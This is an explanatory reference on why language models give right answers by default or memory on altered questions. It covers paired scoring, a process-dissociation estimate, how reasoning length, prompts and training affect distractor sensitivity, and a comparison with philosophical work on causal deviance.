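| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
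| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

### How ordinary accuracy flatters the models

An ordinary test would include only the versions with a constraint and report pA. Claude Opus 4.6 has a perfect pA, but it also chose the constrained action in 18% of its answers to the versions without a constraint, which puts it fourth in selectivity. Ranking by selectivity instead of pA also moves GPT-5.4 from seventh to ninth and DeepSeek R1 from fifth to second.

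Paired scoring counts both versions. If they carry equal weight, a model's accuracy is

½ [pA + (1 − pR)] = (1 + S) / 2

and the ordinary score exceeds this by

½ [pR − (1 − pA)]

The first term in the brackets is how often the model acts on a constraint that isn't there, and the second is how often it misses a real one. Ordinary accuracy is therefore too high whenever the first error is more common than the second, as it was for all ten models. GPT-5.4 had the largest difference, scoring 92% on the ordinary test and about 80% with paired scoring.

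The ordinary score is a valid measure of how often a model gives good advice when a constraint applies, but it is misleading as evidence that the model noticed the constraint. Similarly, a higher score doesn't show that a prompt helped a model notice constraints, since the prompt may have raised the score just by making the model more cautious everywhere.

The human figures are probably somewhat inflated too, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios, keeping only those where the raters mostly agreed about both versions. A new group of raters would probably agree a little less often, so DeepSeek V4 Pro's slightly higher score may not mean much.

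CORE-100 also tests distraction by adding an irrelevant clause to the version with the constraint, such as a remark that the couch has a light grey cover. The models' accuracy changed by at most 2.3 percentage points. This doesn't show that the clause failed to distract them, because a distracted model that fell back on a default would still be right if that default was the constrained action. Such a fallback would cause errors in the versions *without* the constraint, but CORE-100 didn't add irrelevant clauses to those.

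Grading can also go wrong when a question comes in two versions. GPT-5.4 graded a sample of the answers using notes that described the constraint in each scenario. When the constraint had been removed but the notes still mentioned it, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no mistakes in 480 gradings when the notes gave only the question and the correct answer. The main CORE-100 results don't have this problem because a simple program recorded whether each model chose A or B.

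### An estimate borrowed from memory research

Paired results can also give a rough idea of how many right answers were only defaults. The psychologist Larry Jacoby developed a suitable method in 1991 to study memory. Someone who recognises a word from an earlier list may recollect encountering it, or the word may just feel familiar. Balota (2026), in *Attention, memory and consciousness*, describes how Jacoby separated recollection from familiarity.

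In one experiment, people first read words or solved them as anagrams, and then heard other words. In one test, they had to respond "old" to words from either stage, and in another, only to the words they had heard.

Take a word that someone had read. In the first test, both recollection and familiarity lead them to respond "old". In the second, anyone who recollects reading the word will respond "new", so a mistaken "old" comes from familiarity without recollection. If R is the probability of recollection and F the probability that the word feels familiar, then

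first test: P("old") = R + (1 − R)F

second test: P("old") = (1 − R)F

Subtracting the second from the first gives R, and dividing the second by 1 − R gives F. Jacoby called this *process dissociation*.

*The Model Says Walk* doesn't use this method, so the estimate that follows is this reference's own calculation. Suppose that a model responds to the constraint with probability R. Otherwise it follows its default, which favours the constrained action with probability A. When the constraint applies, both routes can lead to the constrained action. When the constraint is absent, only the default can:

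pA = R + (1 − R)A

pR = (1 − R)A

It follows that

R = pA − pR

A = pR / (1 − R)

R equals selectivity. For Llama 4 Scout, R = 0.80 − 0.39 = 0.41 and A = 0.39 / 0.59, or about 0.66. Out of 100 questions where the constraint applies, the model would respond to the constraint in 41 and follow its default in the other 59. The default would be right in about 39 of those 59, so about half of the model's 80 right answers would be defaults.

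In general, the share of right answers that are defaults is pR / pA. This is about 12% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 18% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for GPT-5.4. It is 10% for the human raters, although it would be odd to call those answers accidents. Some people may have preferred the constrained action in both versions. The same could be true of the models, so the lowest percentages shouldn't be taken too literally.

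### How the estimate could go wrong

The most important assumption is that removing the constraint leaves the default unchanged. A model might choose the constrained action in the altered version for a new reason, such as a lamp being too fragile to carry through the streets. The estimate would then count too many defaults. The word "lamp" might also prompt a model to choose carrying, even if its answer doesn't depend on either object's weight. That model would switch to the correct action and appear to have responded to the constraint, so the estimate would count too few defaults.

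The calculation also assumes that a model that notices the constraint will act on it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* gives good reason to doubt this. It tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that couldn't work as described, such as using a slotted spoon to carry water. GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but went along with the request in 44.0% of cases, and avoided the trap in 27.1%. The researchers had selected requests that made models fail, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Still, R is better understood as how often a model acts on the constraint than as how often it notices it.

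Jacoby's critics mostly questioned a different assumption, that the two processes are independent. Some experiments found that people's estimates for recollection and familiarity were correlated, and his defenders replied that averaging over people or words can produce such correlations. For the models, the share pR / pA doesn't rely on independence, because it depends only on what the default does when the model fails to respond to the constraint. Independence matters if we also want to know what the default would have been in the 41 cases where Llama 4 Scout did respond. If the default was the constrained action in 66% of those too, the model could have got about 27 of them right without responding to the constraint.

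There is a clear sign that A varies. *The Model Says Walk* divides the scenarios by type of constraint and pools the answers of all ten models. The last column below shows the result of the same calculation for each type.

| What the constraint is | pA (%) | pR (%) | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object has to be at the destination | 72.9 | 18.8 | 0.41 |
| The chosen means can't do the job | 92.3 | 20.6 | 0.73 |
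| A necessary condition isn't met | 99.5 | 21.5 | 0.98 |
| The place doesn't offer the service | 99.6 | 21.4 | 0.98 |
| A required step or time window is missed | 99.7 | 28.0 | 0.99 |

A model that doesn't respond to the constraint will usually make a visible mistake in the first type, which includes the car wash, but hardly ever in the last three, because its default nearly always agrees with the constraint. Ordinary accuracy is almost perfect in those three types, although the models chose the same action at least a fifth of the time when there was no reason to. In an extreme case, Llama 4 Scout chose correctly in only 28% of its answers when an object had to be at the destination, but in 100% for each of the last three types, so its overall A of 0.66 is an average of very different results.

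Llama 4 Scout mostly behaved consistently within a scenario, so R is closer to the proportion of scenarios in which the constraint changes the answer than to a probability that applies independently to every attempt. If the model had chosen the constrained action with the same two probabilities in every scenario, 80% with the constraint and 39% without it, its most common answer should have switched correctly in about 70 of the 100 scenarios. It switched correctly in 41. In 39 scenarios it usually chose the constrained action in both versions, in 19 it usually chose the other action in both, and in one it switched the wrong way.

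Llama 4 Scout was usually right in 80 scenarios when the constraint applied, and in 39 of those it would usually have given the same answer without the constraint. These counts make the main result easier to understand, but they come from the same answers as the estimate, so they aren't independent support for it.

The distance test raises a more basic problem with process dissociation, which assumes that each answer comes from either the constraint or the default. In the seven open models, both affected the score at once. Removing the constraint may leave an answer unchanged but less certain. So an estimate that half of the right answers are defaults means that the constraint didn't change which action the model chose in those cases, though it may still have had an effect inside the model.

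Researchers could test the method by changing something that should affect only one of the two quantities. Balota describes such a test using the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may spell a different colour. When mismatches became more common, the estimated influence of reading the word fell from 0.56 to 0.30, while the estimate for naming the colour barely changed (from 0.84 to 0.88). For language models, an experimenter could state the decisive fact outright in both versions, saying that the couch is too heavy to carry or that the lamp is light enough. If the method works, R should rise and A should stay about the same. CORE-100 includes the first of these statements but not the second, so its results can't establish whether the method works.

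### Right answers with an old solution inside

When a puzzle has been altered, a model's written solution can show that it was recalling the original. In Unpuzzles, a collection by Malek and colleagues, annotators found material from the original puzzle in 447 of the 776 solutions that eight models gave to the altered versions. Of those 447, 54 (about 12%) still reached the correct answer, compared with about 74% of the solutions without such material.

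The models' accuracy scores imply about 299 correct answers in total, so roughly 18% of them contained material from the wrong puzzle. The proportion varied a lot between models. It was 13 out of 19 for GPT-4o but only 6 out of 58 for o1.

Some of the 54 may not be accidental matches, because the annotators counted any inappropriate material from the original, even a superfluous remark that may have had no effect on the answer. They could count only what the models wrote down, so they would have missed cases where a model recalled an answer and gave it without explanation.

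Unpuzzles is also poorly suited to finding accidental matches, because its altered puzzles generally have different answers from the originals, so a memorised answer is usually wrong. On an ordinary test that includes well-known puzzles, the memorised answer would usually be right, and accidental matches could be much more common.

One of o1's correct answers, to the altered puzzle about chameleons, is particularly hard to classify. The original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, which can never all become the same colour. If there are 15 purple ones instead of 13, all the chameleons can turn maroon.

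The standard proof for the original uses a quantity that no meeting can change. In its solution to the altered puzzle, o1 used

S = P + 2Y (mod 3)

where P and Y are the numbers of purple and yellow chameleons, and "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. (This S has nothing to do with selectivity.) If a purple and a yellow chameleon meet, both turn maroon. P and Y each fall by one, so P + 2Y falls by three and the remainder stays the same. The other two kinds of meeting also leave it unchanged.

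In the original puzzle, P + 2Y = 13 + 30 = 43, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. If all 45 chameleons were one colour, the remainder would be 0, so they can never all become the same colour. In the altered puzzle, P + 2Y = 15 + 30 = 45, which leaves a remainder of 0. If all 47 chameleons were one colour, the remainder would be 2 for purple, 1 for yellow and 0 for maroon. o1 correctly concluded that they could all turn maroon.

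However, the argument has a gap, because an unchanged remainder can show that an outcome is impossible but not that it can be reached. For example, three purple chameleons on their own have the same remainder, 0, as three maroon ones, but they can never turn maroon because they have no chameleon of another colour to meet. o1 didn't point out that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair up, which would have completed the proof.

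o1 seems to have recalled the method and applied it to the new numbers, rather than repeating the memorised answer, which was "no". With 13 purple chameleons, the same calculation gives "no", so this method would get both versions right under paired scoring. But o1 doesn't seem to have worked out the question properly, since it used a method suited to the harder puzzle and missed the simple reason that the answer is "yes". The chameleon answer lies somewhere between an accidental match and a fully reasoned answer, and at least some of the other 53 may too.

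The last step of o1's argument resembles the lucky steps that Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call "fortuitous correctness". The flawed premise in such a step can be true but not enough to support the conclusion. The researchers checked 50 written solutions to altered puzzles from five open models and found that fewer than 6% of the steps were of this kind. About 46% to 51% were logically sound, and the rest contained errors or only restated something.

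This low figure doesn't show that accidental matches are rare. It counts individual steps rather than final answers, and one lucky step can determine the outcome of a long solution. GPT-4o assigned the categories and agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time, so its mistakes could easily outnumber the lucky steps. A model that recalls a correct answer and then writes a sound explanation would also have no steps in this category, even if the explanation played no part in producing the answer.

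## Do longer reasoning, better prompts or training stop the default from winning?

A remedy can raise a model's score by making its answers depend more on the question, or by replacing one default with another that suits the test better. If a prompt warned a model that every riddle contains a trick, the model would probably solve more real riddles but fewer that had been altered to remove the trick. Testing the model on both the original and altered versions of a question can show which has happened. Researchers have tested only some remedies this way, and the results for those are generally less encouraging than for the rest.

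### Longer reasoning and altered puzzles

Malek and colleagues created Unpuzzles by changing a detail in famous puzzles to make them trivially easy. The four models that reason at length lost an average of about 25 percentage points on the altered puzzles, compared with about 43 points for the other six, but differences in the models' age, size or training could explain the gap. The most closely matched pair showed the opposite pattern. On the 64 puzzles with simple answers, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 53% of the altered versions, while its reasoning version, Flash Thinking, solved 36%, although the two were almost level on the originals.

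Yan and colleagues tested two models with and without long reasoning on RoR-Bench, their collection of altered school problems. For both models, long reasoning widened the gap between scores on the original problems and scores on the altered ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 73.7% to 81.9% on the originals, but only from 21.4% to 23.8% on the altered problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose by nearly three points on the originals and fell by nearly two on the altered problems.

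*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more models in this way. It used 80 altered versions of ten well-known puzzles and a set of altered mathematics problems, 34 of them from the AIME, an American competition for school students. These are the percentages of problems that six pairs of models solved. In four pairs, the same model ran with long reasoning switched off and then on.

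| Model | Puzzles, reasoning off | Puzzles, reasoning on | AIME, reasoning off | AIME, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 (off), R1 (on) | 54.0 | 50.6 | 45.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (off), QwQ-32B (on) | 30.2 | 38.4 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

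One of the puzzles is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, in which each mature pair produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs grows as 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is only ever one pair. A model without long reasoning answered correctly. A reasoning model rejected the literal reading as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile, and used the Fibonacci numbers.

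The reasoning model in this example read the altered condition but rejected it, and the scores suggest that this was common. A language model judged whether the opening paragraphs of each answer reflected the altered conditions. On the puzzles, turning reasoning on raised the share of Qwen3-32B's answers that did so from 84% to 96%, but lowered the share of those answers that were correct from 74% to 38%.

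Jang and colleagues also measured how far the old solution had crept into the reasoning. They converted each paragraph into a vector and compared it with the solutions to the original and altered problems. For reasoning with p paragraphs r₁, r₂ and so on,

contamination ratio = (1/p) Σ 1[cos(rᵢ, original solution) > cos(rᵢ, altered solution)]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the paragraph is closer to the original solution and 0 if it isn't. If six paragraphs out of ten are closer to the original, the ratio is 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed until the ratio reached about 0.4, and then fell steeply. In wrong answers, the later parts of the reasoning were more contaminated than the earlier parts. This doesn't prove that the extra length caused the errors, since a model that has already settled on the old solution will naturally keep writing about it.

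One test of whether length was the cause stopped Qwen3-32B's reasoning after 2,000 tokens and inserted a sentence saying that time was limited and it had to answer. Its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the originals fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so its average across both fell from 51% to 40%. The limit kept the model from reasoning its way back to the old solution, but also cut off work that the harder problems needed.

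The researchers got better results by adding a hint to the model's response, stating that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions as given. The best of three such hints raised the score on the altered AIME problems to 42.6% and the score on the originals to 75.7%. On another set of mathematics problems, it raised the altered score from 30.6% to 40.5% and left the original score at 85.5%. A real remedy should do this, raising scores on the altered problems without lowering them on the originals. But the two sets had only 34 and 50 altered problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and the model still failed more than half of them. A similar instruction on RoR-Bench, placed before the question, raised scores by only about five points on average.

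### Longer reasoning and distractors

Reasoning for longer also gives a model more opportunities to use irrelevant text. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions so easy that reasoning could hardly improve the answer. A prompt might say that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits you have; the correct answer was always two.

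With little or no reasoning, the models were almost always right when the distractor was about probabilities. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, its accuracy fell to 85–90% on these problems and to about 80% when the distractor was computer code. In their written reasoning, models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractor and tried to find a use for it. This is capture, and it resembles a student's habit of using every number in a school problem. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 was much steadier, although o3 also tended to write less.

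The researchers compared shorter and longer reasoning in two ways. They asked the model to use different reasoning budgets, and they also let it choose how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The second method is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because an answer may be long because the model is already confused. With five probability distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but it showed no such fall when the researchers set the budget, so the length of its answers may have been mostly a symptom of confusion. Claude Opus 4 became less accurate with longer reasoning under both methods, which makes it more likely that the extra reasoning caused some of its errors.

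*Lost in the Noise* reports that accuracy on NoisyBench, its broad collection of questions with distractors, also fell as reasoning grew longer. That result comes from comparing longer and shorter answers, so it has the same weakness. Models also reasoned for longer when the distractor was more similar to the question, but not when the distractor was longer. They apparently spent the extra tokens deciding whether the similar text was relevant.

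Gema and colleagues then worded trivial questions to resemble famous paradoxes. One question was how many rooms there are, given a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday. The answer is one. Models often compared this to the birthday paradox and began to apply its solution. When the researchers added distractors, accuracy tended to rise, most clearly for o3. They argue that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognise, so the model was more likely to answer the actual question. If so, a distractor can make a memorised answer less likely as well as more likely.

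In another task, longer reasoning led a model away from a default that was right. The researchers gave models a student's habits, such as hours of sleep, hours of study and level of stress, and asked them to predict the student's grade. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. With more reasoning, the model gave more weight to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted the grades less well. When the prompt also included the habits and grades of 16 other students, which the model could check its ideas against, its predictions kept following study time at every length of reasoning.

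### What separates the cases

These results mostly make sense if the benefit of reasoning depends on how much work the question needs. A hard competition problem takes many steps, and a model that skips them will usually fail. Counting an apple and an orange, or one pair of infertile rabbits, takes almost no work. Any further reasoning has to be about something else, and the distractor and the famous solution are the most readily available topics. The 2,000-token limit experiment supports this explanation, because the limit helped on the altered problems but badly hurt performance on the originals.

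But it can't be the whole explanation. The altered puzzles in Unpuzzles are trivial too, and o3 solved three-quarters of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well on the altered puzzles with reasoning on or off. Gema and colleagues also found that longer reasoning did no harm on several older arithmetic tests, including GSM-IC, which adds irrelevant sentences to easy problems. Models evidently use additional tokens differently, presumably because their training rewarded different things. Most of these models date from 2025, and their successors may use long reasoning better.

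### Prompts that point out the irrelevant part

Telling a model that it may ignore irrelevant information has limited value, because the model still has to identify that information. In *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024) first used a small language model to flag any statement whose meaning was far from the question or from the other statements. They then had the main model, GPT-3.5, classify each flagged statement as relevant or irrelevant, and added those classifications to the prompt for the final answer.

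The second step is needed because the first makes mistakes. In a problem that asks for Steve's height after he grows six inches, the first step flagged Mary's height, which is irrelevant, but also the six inches, which are essential.

When Wu and colleagues added this procedure to a prompt with worked examples, accuracy rose by 5.1 and 7.8 points on two sets of problems from GSM-IC, and by 9.2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems not designed to contain distractors. So at least part of the benefit probably came from making the model go through the problem more carefully, not only from removing distractors.

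### Writing down the task

The car wash question needs a different kind of prompt because the difficulty lies in something the question doesn't state. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, February 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a version with the car wash 100 metres away, 20 times under each of six prompts. One prompt used STAR, a template from job interview advice, which makes the model write out the situation, task, action and result before it answers.

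| What the prompt contained | "Drive" answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The adviser role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| The adviser role and the STAR template | 17 |
| The adviser role, the template and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and some further background | 20 |

The facts stated that the car was in the driveway at home, which is all the model needed, yet they helped much less than the template. Jo attributes the template's success to its task line, which was about getting the *car* to the car wash in all 17 correct answers and about the person in the three failures. A model that has just written that the car has to get there is much more likely to continue with "drive".

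This is good evidence that the order of writing matters, but it doesn't show that the template made the model sensitive to the constraint. The experiment never tested a case where driving was the wrong answer, such as a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A template that led the model to write "get the car to the car wash" whenever a car wash came up would have scored just as well.

A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, March 2026), shows how fragile the gain was. With the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt containing the template produced "drive" in all 100 trials. When the same template was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from a working interview-coaching product, the score was 0 out of 20 with one user profile and 6 out of 20 with another. The study didn't test Sonnet 4.6 without the template, so it is unclear how much the template contributed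 to the perfect score.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encouraged the model to state its conclusion first. In one answer from a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the template, identified that the car had to be there and then recommended driving. The sample answers in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* also begin with a verdict and then list reasons for it. One calls the question "trickier than it sounds" before recommending walking.

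That explanation is plausible, but the striking example isn't typical. In the condition that scored zero, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the template didn't just delay the right reasoning. The long prompt also included an instruction to keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which may have left no room for reasoning.

According to the automatic scoring, only two of the six correct answers with the other profile mentioned the constraint. The other four recommended driving without saying that the car had to be there, so they may have been right by accident. Another five answers mentioned the constraint but did not clearly recommend driving. The scoring searched for set phrases and may have missed some mentions, but a simple count of "drive" answers would not show which answers mentioned the constraint.

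### Prompts under paired scoring

*The Model Says Walk* supplies the missing control by including each question in its CORE-100 test both with and without the hidden constraint, which can show whether a prompt improves selectivity. The researchers tried three prompts on four models, instructing them to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into the steps or resources it requires.

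They registered these 12 comparisons in advance, so they couldn't pick out the successes afterwards. The only reliable improvement came from the third prompt, which raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04 from a baseline of 0.84. Six of the 12 estimates were negative. The same prompt lowered GPT-OSS-120B's selectivity by about 0.06, even though it is the prompt most like the task line in the STAR template.

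A prompt can look harmless on an ordinary test but still make a model less selective. Listing the necessary conditions barely changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the constraint applied. But the model chose the constrained action about five percentage points more often when there was no constraint, so its selectivity fell by 0.04.

A fourth prompt, which told the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place in the question was unavailable, had a far larger effect. The researchers left it out of the main comparison because it gives away too much of what they were testing. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on questions with a constraint barely changed, but the rate at which it acted on constraints that weren't there rose by 31 points, and its selectivity fell to about 0.53. The prompt had given the model a new default, and by the estimate used earlier for CORE-100, the share of its right answers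 that were only defaults rose from about 12% to about 45%.

On the same researchers' earlier set of 500 questions, the prompt that lists conditions raised the share that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%, and Llama 4 Scout's share from 51.2% to 57.8%. But all of Llama 4 Scout's gain came from questions without a constraint, where its share rose from 28.4% to 58.2%. On questions with a constraint, which the prompt was supposed to help with, its share fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

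These results don't necessarily contradict the car wash experiments. Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on a question where it gave a quick verdict, so making it write down the task could help a great deal. The four models in the CORE-100 comparison ran with their default reasoning settings and already chose correctly 87% to 100% of the time when the constraint applied. A prompt might still help with rarer questions like the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, but barely change the average over all types of constraint. Finding out would require testing models on both versions of many such questions.

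### Training on questions with distractors

Unlike a prompt, training can change what the model has already learned. The simplest approach is fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

*Lost in the Noise* compares these methods on three open models, using training questions with the same kinds of distractor as NoisyBench and, in some cases, a helpful hint. In one form of reinforcement learning, the model earned a reward only for a correct final answer. In the other, it could earn a second reward, called a *rationale-aware reward*, for quoting or paraphrasing the useful information between two markers while it reasoned. A judge model decided whether to give this second reward by comparing the marked text with the passage that helped.

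Rewarding only the final answer strengthens the default whenever the default happens to be right. The second reward, for finding the useful passage, is there to give the model some credit for reading the prompt.

These are the average scores on NoisyBench, again as harmonic means of its 11 tests.

| Model and distractor | No added training | Fine-tuning | Reward for answer | Reward for answer and passage |
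|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, random documents | 35.7 | 21.2 | 38.1 | 44.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, random conversations | 34.8 | 21.7 | 39.2 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, look-alikes | 24.6 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random documents | 11.6 | 8.9 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, random conversations | 23.0 | 17.4 | 21.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, look-alikes | 6.3 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
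| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random documents | 45.5 | 32.1 | 46.2 | 47.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, random conversations | 49.4 | 34.6 | 50.3 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, look-alikes | 41.6 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The paper gives 55.5 for the last figure in the first row, an increase of 55% over the untrained model. But the harmonic mean of the 11 scores used to calculate it is 44.7, which makes the increase about 25%.

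Rewarding both the passage and the answer did best in all nine rows, while fine-tuning made models worse in eight of them. The researchers attribute the decline to forgetting, where new training damages existing abilities. But the second reward usually added only about two points to the gain from the first, and the largest model gained less than three points from both together. The small models had the big percentage gains, as they had more room to improve.

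There is some direct evidence that the second reward changed how the models reasoned. During training, the share of reasoning that followed the distractor fell further than it did with the reward for answers alone. This suggests less capture by the distractor, but it doesn't show that the useful passage determined the answer, because a model could copy out the right passage and then give the answer it remembered. Researchers could test this by changing a decisive fact in the passage and checking whether the answer changes too.

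Training can also teach a model to ignore distractors, at least when they look nothing like the task. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) describes a model that learned addition from examples surrounded by passages of Shakespeare. Its accuracy fell only slightly as the passages grew. Distractors that resemble real clues are much harder to tell apart from what matters.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (October 2026) uses harder distractors. Each training prompt contains the instruction the model should carry out, up to three competing instructions and up to three pieces of irrelevant data, all in labelled blocks. A separate block identifies the instruction and data to use. The decoys don't change the correct output, so a model that just follows the most prominent command, or the one in a certain position, will often produce the wrong output, and training will correct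 it. The competing instructions come from the same pool as the real ones, so the model can't learn to recognise a decoy by its style.

This kind of training teaches a model to keep its answer the same when irrelevant text changes. To resist a default, the model must also change its answer when one important word changes, so training has to reward that too, for example by including the gift-card version of the car wash question.

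## Is a default that happens to fit the goal a case of causal deviance?

A model that recommends driving to the car wash, whatever the purpose of the trip, is right when the car needs washing. The stated goal may even have helped to produce the answer, for example by triggering a memorised reply. This resembles causal deviance, where an intention succeeds only by a fluke, though the comparison holds for fewer accidental matches than one might expect.

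### The causal theory of action

Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He would also like a bottle of cream soda, and he believes the barber sells it, but that isn't why he goes. Either wish would make sense of the trip, so something else must make the haircut his real reason. Donald Davidson's answer, in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), was that the wish for a haircut caused the trip and the wish for soda did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, which gives this example, calls the causal theory possibly the most widely accepted account of intentional action. In its simplest form, it is:

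a bodily movement is an intentional action if and only if certain mental states of the agent cause it

Davidson at first took these states to be a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Later versions of the theory add an intention, which settles what the person will do.

A single action can be intentional under one description but not under another. Someone who flips a switch to light a room may also alert a burglar. On Davidson's view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are the same action, but it is intentional only under the first description.

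Davidson himself raised the best-known problem for the theory in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief have caused the movement that satisfies the desire, so it counts as an intentional action under the simple theory, even though he never chose to let go.

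This is *basic deviance*, where the causal chain goes wrong between the mental state and the movement. In another example from the same essay, it goes wrong after the movement: a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The difference matters, as Keil explains in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?*, because the climber performed no action at all. His loosening grip was not intentional under any description, whereas the gunman pulled the trigger intentionally, even though he didn't kill his victim intentionally.

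For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a movement is writing the answer. Suppose a model advises someone to walk to the car wash, and the person drives anyway because it is raining. The car gets washed, but the luck comes after the answer, as in the pigs example. In an accidental match, the answer itself fits the goal by luck, so if this is deviance, it must be basic deviance.

### What would make it the right kind of cause?

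Davidson held that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", but he thought it hopeless to spell out what that way is. Keil defends him on the grounds that a complete list of conditions would amount to an exceptionless law connecting beliefs and desires with actions, and Davidson had argued that no such laws exist. The distinction between normal and deviant causal chains isn't found in nature either, since the climber's nerves and muscles obey the same physical laws as everyone else's.

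Other philosophers have proposed that an action must follow the agent's plan, which excludes the pigs because the gunman planned to kill with a bullet. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that even if the plan is more detailed, a different accident can still fit it. If the plan is to shoot the victim in the chest, the bullet might hit a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Real plans are never detailed enough to exclude every accident of this kind.

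Another proposal brings in *motor representations*, the low-level states that control fine movements. In *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?*, Chen (2025) imagines a man who intends to go down on one knee to propose marriage. The stress gives him cramps, which lower him to his knee so smoothly that he notices nothing wrong. His intention and his motor representation both fit the movement, but the cramps caused it. Adding a state that fits the movement therefore doesn't rule out luck.

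Christopher Peacocke (1979) and John Bishop (1989) required *sensitivity*, which means roughly that an intention with different content would have produced a correspondingly different movement. The climber's movement fails this test because his nerves would have loosened his grip just the same if he had intended to let the rope out slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he also would not have let go differently if the rope had been stickier.

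Keil objects that this goes beyond the original theory, which mentions only the events that caused the movement, not what other intentions would have caused. That may just be a reason to enlarge the theory. A harder problem is that the sensitivity can come from somebody else. Di Nucci imagines that Ian shoots at Jen and an invisible superhero takes control of the bullet halfway and steers it exactly where Ian meant it to go. If the superhero would have followed whatever aim Ian had, the bullet's path depended on Ian's intention. Yet on Di Nucci's view, the superhero killed Jen. Similarly, if a second program corrects a model's answers before the user sees them, the final answers may follow the goal closely even though the goal has no effect on the model's own answers.

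In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt looked at what happens during a movement instead of what came before it. A driver who is coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. The car still moves under the driver's *guidance*, because the driver is ready and able to intervene if something goes wrong. The unnerved climber has no such control over his hands.

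Di Nucci argues that guidance should replace the causal theory rather than repair it. The deviant examples all persuade us because the person lacks control. If action requires control, then no set of mental causes is enough to make a movement an action. He accepts that people have intentions and that these may have effects, but he denies that a movement is an action because an intention caused it.

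A defender of the causal theory can answer that control is a certain causal relation between an intention and a movement. Di Nucci rejects several attempts to describe that relation, but this doesn't show that every attempt must fail. Alfred Mele also objected that the driver can be satisfied with the car's motion only if he wants something from it. Di Nucci replies that the driver needs no intention to coast, because an intention to get home would be enough to explain when he would step in. That seems right, but getting home is still a goal. The example shows only that a goal can guide behaviour without a separate intention for each means, so guidance may still require a goal.

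Frankfurt had argued in 1969 that people can be responsible for what they do even if they could not have done otherwise, for example because someone stands ready to force them but never needs to. In *Frankfurt versus Frankfurt*, Di Nucci argues that this example fails if action requires guidance, so Frankfurt can't hold both views. A similar puzzle arises if a model works out its answer properly but a filter would have blocked every other answer.

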